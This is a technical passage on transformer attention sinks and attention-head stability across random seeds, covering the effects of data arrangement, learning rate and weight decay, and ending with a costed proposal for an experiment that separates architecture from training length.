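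How the training text is arranged can move the attention sink. Developers usually join documents and cut them into pieces of equal length, so the first position can hold almost any token. Gu and colleagues tried putting particular tokens there.

| Change to each training sequence | Heads with a sink at position 1 | At position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | not reported |
| Random token at position 1 | 27.03% | not reported |
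| Random tokens at positions 1 and 2 | 1.98% | 14.08% |
| Same fixed token at position 1 | 74.11% | 0.00% |
| Same fixed token at position 2 | 0.00% | 69.03% |

Starting every sequence with the same token quadrupled the share of heads with sinks, with no change to the architecture. Models designed for sequences with a dedicated start token may therefore have more sinks than GPT-2 partly because of how their developers prepared the text. When the fixed token came second, the sink moved to that position, even though only the first token is limited to attending to itself. The causal mask makes the first position a likely sink, but a token that is the same in every sequence can become the sink instead.

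Data may affect other phenomena too, such as the shape of the position vectors in Luo and Love's comparison.

### Learning rate and weight decay

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Gu and colleagues varied it together with the number of steps.

| Learning rate | Steps | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.23% | 3.70 |
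| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 20,000 | 11.21% | 3.78 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2.90% | 3.92 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

At each learning rate with more than one run, longer training produced more sinks. But sinks stayed rare at a low learning rate, even with four times as many training steps to compensate. The model with the lowest loss had sinks in only 6.29% of its heads.

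In the same set of experiments, doubling the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.0008 raised the share by 14 points, and replacing RoPE with learned position vectors raised it by 15. The position result may still be real, but it would be more convincing if it held at several learning rates, since a given rate may suit one design better than the other.

The share of heads with sinks also rose at first across the 7B runs, from 18.6% to 51.5%, as Sun and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0006. Perplexity fell from 11.8 to 10.0 over the same range. Doubling the rate again reduced the share to 39.2% and slightly worsened perplexity.

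Weight decay pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. In AdamW, the version of Adam that both teams used, the update is

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and the last term is Adam's usual update with learning rate $\eta$. In the small models, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of heads with sinks from 15.20% to 18.18%, and 0.5 increased it to 41.08%. Much stronger decay damaged the model. At $\lambda=5$, the loss rose to 5.24 and the sinks practically vanished.

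In the 7B model, removing weight decay reduced the share from 46.0% to 33.8% but more than tripled the largest activation, to 12,275. The larger activation did not produce more sinks, which makes sense because normalisation removes the extra size.

AdamW's $\beta_2$, a setting that developers seldom discuss, controls how slowly old gradients fade from the running average $v$. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 cut the share of heads with sinks to 20.9% and the largest activation to 1,855, but perplexity worsened to 10.7.

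A model in which more heads have sinks is not necessarily better trained. Sun and colleagues call the share of heads with sinks a robust indicator of how well optimisation is going, but their own results only partly support this. When they kept the learning rate from falling below its starting value, the share rose to 56.8% but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. In the small models, a weight decay of 0.5 more than doubled the share but raised the loss from 3.73 to 3.80.

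### How much attention heads differ between seeds

Two models can also differ because they started from different random weights. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* measured this in 26 configurations of GPT-2-style models with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. The researchers trained 50 seeds of each smaller configuration on 2 billion tokens, and five seeds of each GPT-2 small configuration on 9 billion.

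They ran each model on 100 prompts and compared attention patterns. For head $i$ in model $m$, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other model $n$:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of seeds, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $A(p)$ is the head's full table of attention weights on prompt $p$.

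In an 8-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually near the middle, and deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, scores rose slightly and most heads still matched a head at a similar depth.

A score of 0.70 may represent less agreement than it seems to. Suppose two heads each give 60% of their attention to the first token and the other 40% to a single token, but never to the same one. Ignoring the first row, their cosine similarity is

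$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}\approx0.69$$

although they agree on nothing except the sink. Short prompts also inflate the score, because the first token attends only to itself in every head. This may be part of the reason why stability fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

The depth pattern may partly reflect how similar the heads within each layer are. Heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more than heads in middle layers do, so a good match is easier to find there. Subtracting the score of a randomly chosen head in the same layer from each match's score would show how much of the difference in stability remains.

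Weight decay made heads more alike across seeds, especially in the deeper models, and hardly changed perplexity. The comparison is fair for the 8-layer models, which used the same learning rate with and without weight decay. The two GPT-2 small versions differ in both weight decay and learning rate (0.0001 with decay, 0.00005 without), so we can't tell from them which one matters.

The paper links instability to large query weights, because layers with larger weights tended to have lower scores. The correlations are −0.51 and −0.82 for the two versions of GPT-2 small. The two-layer models have correlations of exactly 1 or −1, but these are uninformative because two points always lie on a line.

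The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, but the researchers measured it with a different similarity score, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Removing unstable heads tended to do more damage in later layers than earlier ones, though the correlations were small and noisy. If this result holds up, some of the heads that matter most for a prediction are hard to find again in a second training run of the same model.

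A difference between models has to exceed this variation before it can be attributed to architecture. If middle-layer heads in GPT-2-style and Llama-style models had a match score of 0.68, and two seeds of either design had a score of 0.70, architecture would explain very little. The baseline should also come from models with similar training, and all of these models were trained on at most a few hundred tokens per parameter.

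Larger collections of seeds exist for other models. According to the same paper, the PolyPythias project trained Pythia variants with nine seeds and mainly studied their performance and how they represent linguistic features. Michaelov and colleagues followed six seeds each of a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba model and the recurrent model RWKV through training. They concluded that the phases of behaviour are consistent across architectures. Consistent behaviour doesn't imply matching attention heads, and Mamba and RWKV don't have attention heads.

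### An experiment that would separate design from training

The missing experiment would compare GPT-2 small with a model that has the same number of parameters but uses RoPE, SwiGLU, RMSNorm and shared keys and values. Each design would train on 10 billion tokens and, in separate runs, on 1 trillion, with five seeds for each combination.

A common estimate of training compute is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

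where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The factor of 6 covers a multiplication and an addition for each parameter on the way forward, and twice as many operations on the way back. This leaves out the attention scores, which would add roughly 15% for GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens.

| | 10 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 81 | 8,100 |
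| Operations per run | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations for ten runs | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The long runs account for 99% of the cost, so making the short ones cheaper would save almost nothing. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a 2024 estimate by Karpathy of about $2,000 for training a 350-million-parameter model, the size of a small GPT-3. If the model is trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, training takes 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations. At the same price per operation, one long run would cost about $2,400 and all twenty runs about $24,000.

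Training with less efficient code would take considerably more processor time. MosaicML reports training a 114-million-parameter GPT-2 on 6.7 billion tokens in 8 hours and 25 minutes, using eight A100 processors. At that speed, a single long run would take about 11,000 processor-hours, or 57 days on the same machine.

For any measurement $y$, such as the share of heads with sinks, the most useful quantity is the interaction between design and training:

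$$I=(y_{\text{new, long}}-y_{\text{old, long}})-(y_{\text{new, short}}-y_{\text{old, short}})$$

If $I$ is near zero, the effect of the design doesn't depend on training length. If the designs differ after 10 billion tokens but not after 1 trillion, one of them learns more slowly. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern for stored facts, where the disadvantage of gated MLPs disappeared once each fact had appeared often enough in training.

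Five seeds would be enough to detect fairly small effects. If the share of heads with sinks has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds, the standard error would be about 1.3 points for the difference between two designs and about 1.8 points for $I$.

All runs should draw on a corpus of at least a trillion tokens. Reaching a trillion tokens with OpenWebText would take about 110 passes, which would mix the effects of long training with those of repeated data. The researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each design but use the same weight decay and start-token rule for all of them.

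This experiment would show whether the new components make a difference together. To find out which one is responsible, the researchers could also replace each of the four separately in GPT-2. That makes six designs and 60 runs, which would cost roughly $72,000 by Karpathy's estimate.

Liquid AI's two 350M models allow a first test that needs less compute. Both use the LFM2 architecture, but the company extended pre-training from 10 to 28 trillion tokens for the newer one. It also added large-scale reinforcement learning, so it would be better to compare the base versions if both are available. LFM2 relies mostly on short convolutions and has few attention blocks, which limits how much it can show about GPT-2's heads. The comparison could still show whether massive activations keep shrinking with far more training than the 7B runs had.
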